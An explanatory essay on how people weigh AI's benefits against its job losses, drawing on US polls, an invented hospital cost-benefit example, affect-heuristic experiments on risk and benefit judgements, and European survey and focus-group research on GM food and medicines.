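Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults about this. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

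Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew's share was lower even though its question covered twenty years, probably because it included undecided respondents. Without them, about 83% of Pew's respondents expected fewer jobs.

These expectations do not contradict the employment data, which cover less than four years and provide little evidence about the next ten or twenty. AI executives also disagree about the future of jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

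People who expect AI to cause job losses can still expect benefits from it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the research company CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have been more favourable about growth than about jobs. (If each answer is scored as +1, 0 or −1, the averages differ by 0.404, and one person's two scores can differ by at most 2.) So a good number of people seem to judge AI's effects separately.

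Personal experience is less informative than it looks. Berkowitz also mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If each person who loses a job has 50 acquaintances who hear about it, and no two of these circles overlap, one lost job per 200 people is enough to produce a figure of about 25%. The people who lost those jobs may also have been wrong to blame AI.

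### Concentrated losses and dispersed gains

Job losses can be concrete while the gains that come with them are diffuse. When an insurer replaces a worker with software, the worker loses an income on a particular day, and friends and family know about it. If the software makes insurance slightly cheaper, millions of customers each save a few pounds a year and hardly notice.

How badly an effect hurts someone is separate from how easily it can be traced to AI. A graduate who spends a year failing to find work as a programmer suffers a heavy loss, but nobody can confidently blame it on AI. The labour economist Guy Berger expects many such personal losses even if total employment barely changes. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he forecasts disruption that is often very unpleasant for the workers it affects, alongside many new opportunities.

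Trade offers a precedent. In a 2013 study, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets and found that those most exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people outside the labour force. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. The imports also lowered prices for shoppers across the country. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager later estimated that trade with China gave American consumers gains worth about $400,000 for each job it displaced. The total gain may well have exceeded what the displaced workers lost, but instead of going to them it was spread across more than 100 million households, at less than half a cent each per job.

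The effects of Chinese imports on jobs were easier to measure than those of AI. Imports competed with some industries far more than others, and those industries' factories were clustered, so researchers could compare places. ChatGPT became available to offices everywhere at once. There are still some regional differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. But the clearest differences so far are between age groups and occupations, and the difficulties of individual young people are harder to notice than a factory closure.

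Governments can compensate a dismissed worker, but not someone who would have been hired if AI did not exist, because nobody knows who that person is. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to put full employment ahead of cash payments, Irwin and Brown report. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. Such a policy could help people whose loss nobody can identify.

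### Weighing cancers against jobs: an invented example

In this invented example, a health service adopts an AI system that reads scans and handles the related paperwork. In its first year the system finds 100 extra cancers, and 80 clerks lose their jobs. The service can't have one effect without the other, and the wages it saves exactly cover the cost of the system.

Both the benefit and the harm depend on what would have happened without AI. Suppose early detection makes a difference to 50 of the 100 women, while the others would have done just as well without it. If each of the 50 gains something worth £60,000, the benefit is £3.0 million. Suppose also that 40 of the clerks would have lost their jobs to budget cuts anyway, so AI is responsible for the other 40 job losses. If each of those 40 clerks is out of work for ten months and loses £3,000 a month, the harm is £1.2 million. The net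 gain is £1.8 million.

Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £3.0m | £1.2m | +£1.8m |
| AI caused all 80 job losses | £3.0m | £2.4m | +£0.6m |
| Each pound the clerks lose counts double | £3.0m | £2.4m | +£0.6m |
| Both of these changes | £3.0m | £4.8m | −£1.8m |
| The clerks are out of work for 30 months | £3.0m | £3.6m | −£0.6m |
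| Early detection helps only 15 women | £0.9m | £1.2m | −£0.3m |

The verdict stays the same if the baseline for the jobs changes, or if the clerks' losses get extra weight, as they might if the clerks are poorer than average. It changes if both adjustments are made together. Unemployment lasting more than 25 months would reverse the verdict on its own, and so would a medical baseline under which early detection helps fewer than 20 women.

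The time horizon matters even more. A second year of screening would bring the same benefit again with no new redundancies, which would be enough to turn every loss in the table into a gain. But this assumes that the clerks find work that would otherwise have gone undone. If they take posts that other people would have filled, those people are unemployed instead and the harm continues.

Now suppose the service leaves 40 posts empty as clerks retire, instead of dismissing anyone because of AI. Its records would show 100 extra cancers found and no redundancies, an apparent gain of £3.0 million. If the 40 people who would have filled those posts each spend ten more months out of work, the harm is still £1.2 million, but the service has no record of who they are.

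## Experiments on why people treat risk and benefit as opposites

Adding up cancers found and jobs lost, as in the hospital example, assumes that people can judge a benefit and a harm separately. Psychologists have reason to doubt this, because in many studies, the more risk people see in a technology, the less benefit they see in it. Experiments have since shown that information about one changes people's view of the other, but they haven't established why. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgements on a single feeling about the technology.

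### The puzzle

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, some for risk and others for benefit. The study found little relation between the two ratings, although *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) cites it as evidence that people see risk and benefit as opposites. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and got the same result, with one rating accounting for only 0.5% of the variation in the other. Smoking and handguns scored high on risk and low on benefit, and vaccinations did the reverse, but nuclear power and firefighting scored high on both, and food colouring low on both.

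Even the absence of a relation is odd, because risk and benefit should arguably go together. Finucane and colleagues point out that societies tend to ban things that are both useless and dangerous. Suppose equal numbers of technologies are useful and safe, useful and dangerous, useless and safe, and useless and dangerous. The correlation between usefulness and danger is then zero, on a scale from −1 (one falls as the other rises) to +1 (the two rise together perfectly). If governments ban everything in the last group, the correlation among the remaining technologies is +0.5.

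This argument is about what the world is probably like, and Finucane and colleagues did not measure real risks and benefits to check it. Cigarettes are an obvious exception, since they are still on sale. But the argument gives a reason to be surprised if people consistently see useful things as safe.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tended to rate risky activities and technologies as low in benefit, and beneficial ones as low in risk. The pattern was linked to how favourably people felt about each item overall, and those who liked something tended to rate it as both safe and useful. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confuse risk with benefit.

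Such confusion wouldn't necessarily stop people from trading risk off against benefit. Fischhoff and colleagues also asked how much safer or riskier each technology could be and still be acceptable. People accepted somewhat more risk from technologies with higher average ratings for benefit, as they would have to if they were weighing the two. The correlation was 0.31 among those who had rated benefit and 0.42 among those who had rated risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study, they found no such link; the correlations were slightly negative and could be due to chance. So it is unclear whether people make this trade-off reliably.

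### The affect heuristic and its four predictions

Finucane and colleagues propose that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative feelings, which build up over a lifetime. Someone judging how risky nuclear power is could recall accident records and weigh them up, but it is much easier to consult the feeling. They can then consult the same feeling to judge how useful nuclear power is. A person who dislikes nuclear power will therefore tend to call it both dangerous and not very useful. Finucane and colleagues do not claim that feeling is the only influence on these judgements, and they expect its importance to vary between situations.

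The theory predicts that people who read that a technology's risk is high will feel worse about it and rate its benefit lower, while people who read that the risk is low will rate the benefit higher. Similarly, people who read that the benefit is high should rate the risk lower, and those who read that the benefit is low should rate the risk higher.

The theory is testable because these predictions could turn out to be false. A reader who judged risk and benefit separately would change only the rating that the information was about. For example, news that a power station is safe would lower their rating of its risk but not change their rating of its benefit, because the news isn't about how much electricity it produces.

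### Ratings under time pressure

The first experiment by Finucane and colleagues was based on the idea that consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing evidence. If so, people in a hurry should rely more on their feelings, and their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed.

Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones, from 1 to 7 for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Of these students, 28 had 5.2 seconds for each rating, timed by a clock on the screen, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

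The results depend on what is compared with what:

| Correlation between risk and benefit ratings | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, compared across items | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| One person's ratings, compared across items (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different people's ratings of the same item (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

(The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would otherwise have a large influence.)

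The first two rows compare different technologies, so they may partly reflect real differences between them. Alcohol, for example, may really be riskier and less useful than railways. The third row avoids this problem by comparing different students' ratings of the same technology. A negative correlation for cars means that students who rated cars as more dangerous than their classmates did also tended to rate them as less useful. This comparison is also the most relevant to AI, where the question is why people disagree about the same technology.

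In that third comparison, the time limit made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 items. The largest change was for alcoholic drinks, from 0.07 without the limit to −0.71 with it. For nuclear power, it fell from −0.07 to −0.30.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each correlation comes from fewer than 30 people. In a group of 26, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. The same students also rated all 23 items, so the items are not independent tests. When Finucane and colleagues tested the second row, which gives one figure per student, the difference was borderline (p = 0.05) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.11, which is not significant.

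The time pressure was also mild. Students with the limit took about 101 seconds to rate the risks, and students without it took about 127, a difference of roughly one second per item. Losing that second seems unlikely to change how people think as much as the third row implies.

When these students had no time limit, the correlation between their risk and benefit ratings was −0.12, which means that one rating accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the other. Knowing how risky someone thought a technology was would hardly have helped anyone guess how useful that person thought it was. This is poor support for the idea that people see each technology as wholly good or wholly dangerous.

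Some of these correlations were weaker than those in the earlier American study. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have felt hurried too, because their ratings were part of a longer experiment. Cultural differences are another possible explanation.

### One-sided information

The second experiment tested the four predictions directly with 219 students at the University of Oregon (the paper also gives the number as 213, but the four groups add up to 219). The students rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They each then read a short passage about each technology and rated all three again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low.

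The low-risk passage on nuclear power described a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant. It said that even Three Mile Island, the most serious American nuclear accident, had not harmed anyone's health. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention any benefits.

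In ten of the twelve combinations of passage and technology, the average for the other rating moved as the theory predicted. The exceptions were the low-benefit passages on nuclear power and food preservatives.

Individual students were much less consistent. A passage moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases (219 students and three technologies). Among those cases, the other rating moved as predicted in 45%, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. So both ratings moved as predicted in only about 150 cases, or 23% of the total.

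The shifts were also too small to completely reverse students' views. After reading the reassuring passage, the average student still rated nuclear power's risk above the midpoint of the scale, and now rated its benefit above it too. This looks more like ambivalence than a belief that nuclear power is wholly good.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They used the original passages and published their plans before collecting the data. They also improved on the original analysis, which had relied heavily on counting how often ratings moved in the predicted direction, ignoring how far they moved, and had not accounted for each person giving three sets of ratings.

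Three of the four predictions held:

| What people read | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had little benefit rated its benefit considerably lower, so they had taken in the passage. But they did not also rate the technology as more dangerous, as predicted. If anything, they rated it as slightly safer. This is unlikely to be a fluke, since the same prediction had failed for two of the three technologies in the original experiment.

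Efendic and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Learning about a small benefit may not arouse much feeling, whereas learning about a danger does. People may also sense that useless technologies are unlikely to be very dangerous, because nobody would tolerate them if they were.

A third possibility is that ratings drift when people give them twice. Neither experiment had a group that rated everything again without reading about risk or benefit, so nobody knows how large any drift was. If perceived risk would have fallen by 0.38 points on the second rating anyway, the high-benefit passages lowered it by a further 0.24 and the low-benefit passages raised it by 0.24 from that lower level, as the theory predicts.

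Comparing the high and low versions of each passage avoids this problem, because any drift should affect both groups equally. The change in perceived benefit differed by 1.75 points between people who read that risk was high and people who read that it was low. The change in perceived risk differed by only 0.48 points between people who read that benefit was high and people who read that it was low. The risk passages changed perceived risk somewhat more than the benefit passages changed perceived benefit, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

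If the same is true of AI, news about its dangers would make people think it less useful, while good news about its uses would do much less to calm their fears. This is a guess, because people had known about these three technologies for decades and may react differently to a newer one.

### Feeling, or something else?

Efendic and colleagues interpret their result cautiously. Both they and Finucane and colleagues showed that changing people's judgement of either risk or benefit changes their judgement of the other. But neither team showed that feeling connects the two judgements, and several other explanations fit much of the evidence.

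#### Net judgements

When people are asked to rate a risk or a benefit, they may instead give a net judgement, subtracting some of one from the other. Someone rating the risk of surgery, for example, may think "it's dangerous, but it saves lives" and give a lower number. People can weigh risk and benefit in this way without relying on feelings.

Only a little subtraction is needed to produce the correlations in the time-pressure experiment. Suppose people's real views of risk (*r*) and benefit (*b*) are unrelated and vary equally, but they report *r* − *kb* for risk and *b* − *kr* for benefit, where *k* is the share they subtract. The correlation between the two reports is then:

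−2*k* / (1 + *k*²)

If people subtract a fifth (*k* = 0.2), the correlation is −0.38, almost exactly the average that Finucane and colleagues found under time pressure. A shared feeling that accounted for 38% of the variation in each rating could produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

Finucane and colleagues designed both experiments to rule out careful reasoning as the cause. They argue that subtracting benefit from risk takes effort, so time pressure should weaken its effects, but the correlation became stronger. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment was small. The passages are less useful for ruling out subtraction. They are evidence that readers don't keep risk and benefit entirely separate, but a reader who subtracts would also report a lower risk after learning of a greater benefit.

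The best evidence for net judgements comes from the studies that found no inverse relation. Fox-Glassman and Weber, following the 1978 instructions, told one group to judge gross benefits and ignore the risks, and another to judge gross risks and ignore the benefits. The relation between average risk and average benefit disappeared. If feeling were the main cause, the relation should have remained, because people who dislike smoking would still have rated it as useless in the first group and dangerous in the second.

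However, these studies also differed from later ones in that each person rated only risk or only benefit, and the list of items was different. Researchers could settle the matter by giving everyone the same items and randomly choosing who is told to ignore benefit when rating risk, and vice versa. If the instruction removes the inverse relation, people were probably making net judgements.

Net judgement also has difficulty explaining the results for the low-benefit passages. If people were subtracting benefit from risk, they should have reported more risk when the benefit shrank, but they did not.

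#### Inference

People may also draw sensible conclusions from what they read. The high-benefit passage on nuclear power said that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity, so a reader could infer that the plants had been running for years without killing many people. The low-risk passage said that the federal government monitored the industry heavily, so a reader might suppose that the industry was useful enough to justify the effort.

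This would explain why the low-benefit passages failed. The nuclear power passage said that reactors produced only a small percentage of the nation's electricity and that other sources could replace them, which is no reason to think a reactor is more dangerous. It may even suggest that there are few reactors, and so less risk to the country as a whole, which is the risk the original question was about. Inference fits this result better than feeling or net judgement does, though it is easy to find an explanation once the result is known.

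Efendic and colleagues also found that the passages changed the second rating largely by changing the first. People who changed their view of the risk also changed their view of the benefit. This is the expected result if people inferred one from the other, but a change of feeling could also have moved both ratings.

Researchers could test whether inference explains the effect by telling some readers that regulators license power stations on safety alone and never consider whether the country needs them. A licence would then be no evidence of usefulness. If reassuring news about safety still raised perceived benefit as much as it does without that information, inference could not be the main reason for the rise.

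Another way to test the explanation is to change people's feelings without giving them any information about the technology. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which photographs of flooded houses made people rate the risk of flooding higher. But the photographs also informed people about what a flood does. Mood is a cleaner test because it provides no information about the technology, but the findings on mood conflict. In an earlier experiment, a bad mood strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. Among the Americans in the replication, the relation was slightly stronger in people who felt good, but few of the Americans felt bad, and the researchers measured their mood without trying to change it.

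#### Trust and the meaning of words

Trust could explain why people who rate a technology's benefits higher tend to rate its risks lower, even if their feelings about the technology play no part. People who trust the companies that build it and the officials who inspect it may believe them both when they say it works and when they say it is safe, while people who distrust them may believe neither claim.

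The source of a passage could matter in a similar way. A reader who sees only good news may infer that the writer approves of the technology, and adopt that opinion if the writer seems trustworthy. One test would be to tell half the readers that a coin toss decided which side they would read, so they would have no reason to take the choice of passage as a sign of anyone's opinion. Another would be to attribute the same words to a manufacturer for some readers and to an independent scientist for others.

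Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, asking how risky nuclear power is would be nearly the same as asking how beneficial it is, and the answers would be opposed even if people's beliefs about deaths and electricity were separate. Asking for quantities would help show whether beliefs about the benefits change. If people who read that nuclear power is dangerous also lowered their estimates of how many homes it supplies, that would be stronger evidence than if they only called it less beneficial.

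These explanations can all be partly right, but they have different implications for public judgement. If people report net judgements, they are already weighing benefits against harms, and the problem is only that the survey question doesn't separate the two. If they infer one from the other, they are working from incomplete information, and more complete information should help. If they rely on a single feeling about AI, facts about its benefits and risks will affect their answers partly by making them like AI more or less.

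### What experiments on AI have tested

No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full design with AI. Such an experiment would tell some people only about a benefit, such as the extra cancers detected in the Swedish trial, and others only about a risk. Everyone would rate AI's benefits and risks before and afterwards. It would be striking if people who had read about the cancers then expected fewer young office workers to lose their jobs to AI, because the trial has nothing to do with those jobs.

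Correlations between ratings of risk and benefit are no substitute for experiments, and they also vary between studies. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites some research in which people who see more risk in AI see less benefit, and a growing body of research in which people rate AI high on both.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) report the two closest experiments, both from Germany, in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the chatbot 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale and rated it 0.35 points more useful. The difference in usefulness was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

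Those figures apply only to articles that described the chatbot in neutral terms. Other versions described it as warm and empathetic, or as precise and objective. With the warm description, the progress version made almost no difference to how useful readers found the chatbot. With the precise one, readers of the progress version rated it about a quarter of a point less useful than readers of the risk version did. The effect is not strong, since a few changes of wording made it disappear or reverse.

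Silva Luna and colleagues also measured fear and hope, so their experiments help show whether emotion connects judgements of risk and benefit. In the first experiment, neither emotion explained the article's effect. In the second, 868 people read a version of an article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Which version they read had no clear overall effect on how useful they found the chatbot. But people who read the risk version were more afraid, and more fearful people rated the chatbot as less useful. This indirect effect through fear was about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale.

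The effect is in the direction the affect heuristic predicts, but it is tiny. The researchers randomly assigned which articles people read but not how fearful they were, so something else about fearful people could explain their lower ratings. The experiments also did not include perceived risk as an outcome, so they could not test whether good news about AI makes it seem safer.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for a connection between two kinds of harm rather than between risk and benefit. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Reading about catastrophe did not draw attention away from problems such as biased software, which some critics had feared it would. This finding does not show whether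 hearing about either kind of harm changes people's view of AI's usefulness.

PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes another experiment, based on a scenario in which a company adopts generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that this would have a net positive effect on the company's workforce. As the probability fell, support for the adoption fell too, more sharply among women than among men. People who had already decided that AI was wholly good or wholly dangerous would have had no reason to respond to the odds. But because the scenario combined gains and losses into one net effect, participants did not have to weigh them against each other.

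## Gene technology in Europe: medicines accepted, modified food opposed

In the late 1990s, Europeans broadly supported using gene technology to make medicines, but many opposed using it to make food. They judged the technology differently depending on its use, although they may have judged each use by a single feeling. Researchers disagree about why people rejected the food. Some blame exaggerated fears, while others point to a lack of obvious benefits or to distrust of the companies and officials responsible.

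### How the dispute began

Genetic modification (GM) means changing an organism's DNA in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Bacteria with a human gene can make insulin for people with diabetes. Maize with a gene from a bacterium can produce a toxin that kills insect pests, and some modified soya can survive a weedkiller that kills the weeds around it.

The public dispute began in 1996, when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. Manufacturers put ingredients from these crops into many everyday foods without labelling them. A scandal had also broken that March over BSE, or mad cow disease, which people can catch from infected beef. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that the European Union authorised no new GM products after April 1998, and that its environment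 ministers began an unofficial moratorium in June 1999.

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, by the social psychologist George Gaskell (2000), describes how a small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to sell nothing with GM ingredients. Other chains followed, mainly to avoid losing customers, but some shoppers took their decisions as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years.

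### Seven uses of one technology

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) lists seven rounds on biotechnology, in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The 1999 round is especially useful because 16,082 people answered the same questions about seven uses of the technology, saying whether each was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

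Broadly, the less useful people found an application on average, the riskier and less acceptable they thought it was. Genetic tests for inherited diseases got the best ratings, followed by medicines, bacteria that clean up oil spills, and cloned human cells for replacing diseased ones. GM crops came next, then animals cloned to produce medicines in their milk, and finally GM food.

Gaskell also sorted people by their four answers, treating each as a yes or no. Only three of the sixteen possible combinations were common. Two kinds of supporter found a use useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, but differed on whether it was risky. Complete opponents found it useless, risky, unacceptable and not worth encouraging. These are their shares of everyone in the 1999 survey:

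| Use | Support, no risk seen | Support despite risk | Complete opposition | Other or incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests | 28% | 22% | 5% | 45% |
| Medicines | 20% | 23% | 6% | 51% |
| Cleaning up pollution | 19% | 20% | 7% | 54% |
| Cloning human cells | 15% | 23% | 10% | 52% |
| Crops | 15% | 15% | 15% | 55% |
| Cloning animals | 11% | 15% | 19% | 55% |
| Food | 10% | 11% | 24% | 55% |

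24% of people completely opposed GM food and only 6% completely opposed GM medicines, so at least 18% completely opposed the food but not the medicines. More than half of the people who clearly supported the medicines also thought they were risky. These people did not see gene technology as wholly good or wholly dangerous.

Even clear supporters of GM food had doubts. Half of those who saw no risk to society agreed that GM food threatened the natural order, and 40% thought it posed dangers for future generations. Complete opponents came closer to an all-or-nothing view, finding nothing good in GM food on any of the four questions.

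Gaskell's headline figures, which leave out everyone in the last column, show opposition to GM food rising from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. Among everyone surveyed, complete opposition rose only from 20% to 24%, while clear support fell from 32% to 21%. Clear support for GM medicines fell further, from 59% to 43%, but complete opposition to them stayed at 6%. The dispute over food may have made people less sure about the medicines without turning them against them.

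The wording of the questions probably widened the gap between medicines and food. The medicines question mentioned insulin for diabetics, while the food question mentioned extra protein, longer shelf life and a different taste. People were therefore comparing a treatment that keeps patients alive with fairly minor improvements to food. The survey can't show how they would have rated a modified food that prevented a serious disease.

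### Was the problem a lack of benefits?

Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, argue that Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. They used two other statements from the 1999 survey: "GM food will bring benefits to many people" and "GM food poses no risk to future generations". The answers of 4,524 people put them into four groups:

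| Group | What they saw in GM food | Share of people | Share of the group supporting GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | Risk, no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | Neither | 6% | 27% |

Overall, about 33% of these people supported GM food. A rough calculation shows why benefits might matter more than risks. Suppose a campaign convinced everyone that GM food was safe, without changing their views of its benefits. If the people it persuaded then behaved like those who already thought GM food was safe, support would rise to 44%. If the campaign instead convinced everyone that GM food was beneficial, without changing their views of its risks, support would rise to 58%.

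Gaskell and colleagues also suggest that the groups reached their decisions in different ways. The trade-off group may have weighed benefit against risk, while the sceptics may have used something like a lexicographic rule, deciding on the most important attribute and considering others only to break a tie. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

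Suppose two shoppers both rate an ordinary tomato 5 for benefit and 3 for risk, because of pesticide residues, and a modified one 4 for benefit and 1 for risk. The first shopper subtracts risk from benefit, gets 2 for the ordinary tomato and 3 for the modified one, and buys the modified one. The second uses a lexicographic rule, comparing benefit first and considering risk only if there is a tie, and so buys the ordinary one. The second shopper would switch if the modified tomato's benefit rose to 6, even if its risk also rose, but not if only its risk fell to zero.

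Gaskell and colleagues tested their idea with a regression, a method for estimating how support varies with perceived benefit and perceived risk. They included an interaction between the two to check whether the effect of perceived risk depended on perceived benefit, and found that it did. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, predicted support on a four-point scale was about 0.7 points lower for those who saw the most risk than for those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the difference was only about 0.3 points. The interaction remained after they adjusted for trust, knowledge of biology, gender, education and optimism about technology.

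This is good evidence that perceived risk matters less to people who see no benefit, but weak evidence for a lexicographic rule. Adding the interaction raised the share of variation in support that the regression explained from 27.0% to only 27.3%. Perceived risk still made some difference to people who saw no benefit, whereas under a strict lexicographic rule they would have ignored it.

Someone who weighs benefit against risk would also reject a product with no benefit, because any risk, however small, would outweigh it. Gaskell and colleagues caution that the groups may have given different weights to benefit and risk, and say they did not separately measure how important each was to people.

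The survey also can't show whether people opposed GM food because they saw no benefit in it, or denied that it had benefits because they already disliked it, as the affect heuristic predicts. If dislike came first, a campaign about the benefits would achieve less than the calculation above implies.

Gaskell and colleagues offer mobile phones as a comparison. Despite frequent warnings that phones might damage the brain, more people used them every year because they were useful. The comparison is suggestive, but people chose to buy phones, whereas without labels they could not easily avoid GM ingredients.

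### Had the public misread the risks?

Many scientists and officials had a simpler explanation for the opposition, which was that the public overestimated the risks of GM crops, perhaps because campaigners and journalists had spread alarm. Risk assessments had found no dangers unique to these crops, and the benefits seemed obvious to the experts. They proposed giving people accurate information about risk from sources they trusted.

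Some of the evidence supports this view. Of the 4,524 people in the four groups, 80% saw a risk to future generations, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' assessments. People who scored higher on a biology quiz were also less likely to be sceptics. But among people who saw a benefit, those who knew more biology were no less likely to see a risk. Trust made more difference. Each extra point on a scale of trust in government, industry and shops raised the odds of being relaxed, rather than seeing a trade-off, by about 50%. Teaching people genetics would therefore probably have done little to reassure them.

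Some of the experts also exaggerated the public's ignorance. Marris and colleagues often heard them say that 70% of Europeans believed only genetically modified tomatoes had genes. In the 1999 survey, 35% gave that answer, 35% correctly rejected it and 30% said they didn't know.

### What people said in discussion groups

In the PABE project, Marris and colleagues studied the dispute through group discussions. They recruited 55 groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. Each group had 6 to 11 people and talked for two hours, and some met twice. In the main set of discussions, the researchers spent the first half hour on food and farming in general to see whether anyone would bring up GM unprompted.

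Most participants were ambivalent, and the same person would often argue both for and against GM crops. Some liked the idea of using less pesticide, for instance, but doubted that it would happen. Many wanted to know why anyone needed these crops, who would gain from them and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They tended to become more hostile as the discussion went on because they had no satisfactory answers to these questions.

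The participants accepted that everyday life is risky and that nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology. They objected to officials' failure to admit this, and did not demand the "zero risk" that many officials supposed they wanted. In response to a regulator's statement that there was no evidence of harm, they said that this was not evidence of safety. They saw the handling of BSE as typical of how institutions behave, and expected the same mistakes with GM food.

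This helps explain why medicines seemed different. A patient who takes the risk of a medicine also stands to gain from it. A doctor explains the possible side effects, the patient can refuse or stop the treatment, and regulators can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. Participants thought companies would get most of the benefit from GM food, while everyone who ate it would bear the risk.

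But they tended to want gene technology in medicine only for serious illnesses with no alternative treatment, and they feared that crops modified to produce drugs would end up in the food supply. Few knew that medicines from GM bacteria were already in common use, so some of the apparent public acceptance may have been a lack of awareness.

The discussions support Gaskell and colleagues' emphasis on benefits, but suggest that people consider benefits to others as well as to themselves. Participants asked whether society needed GM food, including whether it would help poor countries. One said modified tomatoes would be worth trying if tomatoes were dying out. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that GM food lacked a benefit "for the consumer", but their survey statement was about benefits to "many people", which fits this broader idea better.

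The discussion groups can't show how common these views were, because the researchers chose participants for variety, not to represent the population. But the survey figures may understate ambivalence, because the survey's four groups exclude anyone who gave a neutral answer or didn't know. About half of the survey's participants received the statements on GM food, so the people excluded must make up over 40% of those asked. Many of them may have had the same mixed feelings as the people in the discussions.

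### European opinion since then

Opposition to GM food lasted well beyond the 1990s. In 2010, Eurobarometer surveyed 30,800 people in 32 countries, and Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010) reported that entrenched views about GM food remained, although the wider crisis of confidence in technology and regulation had passed. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reported in its digest *Eurobarometer* (2010) that support had declined since 1996 and that only 5% of people strongly supported GM food.

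The most recent EU-wide survey, Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), covered about 26,400 people and measured concern about GM food, not support for it. When people described in their own words what worried them about food, 6% mentioned GM or biotechnology. When they chose concerns from a list of topics they had heard of, 25% picked GM ingredients and 39% picked pesticide residues. Only 9% picked newer biotechnology such as genome editing, which changes DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species.

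The low figure for genome editing partly reflects how few people know about it. Only the 37% who had heard of it could pick it, and about a quarter of them did. Among the 59% who had heard of GM ingredients, about four in ten picked them. Genome editing still worries people less, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

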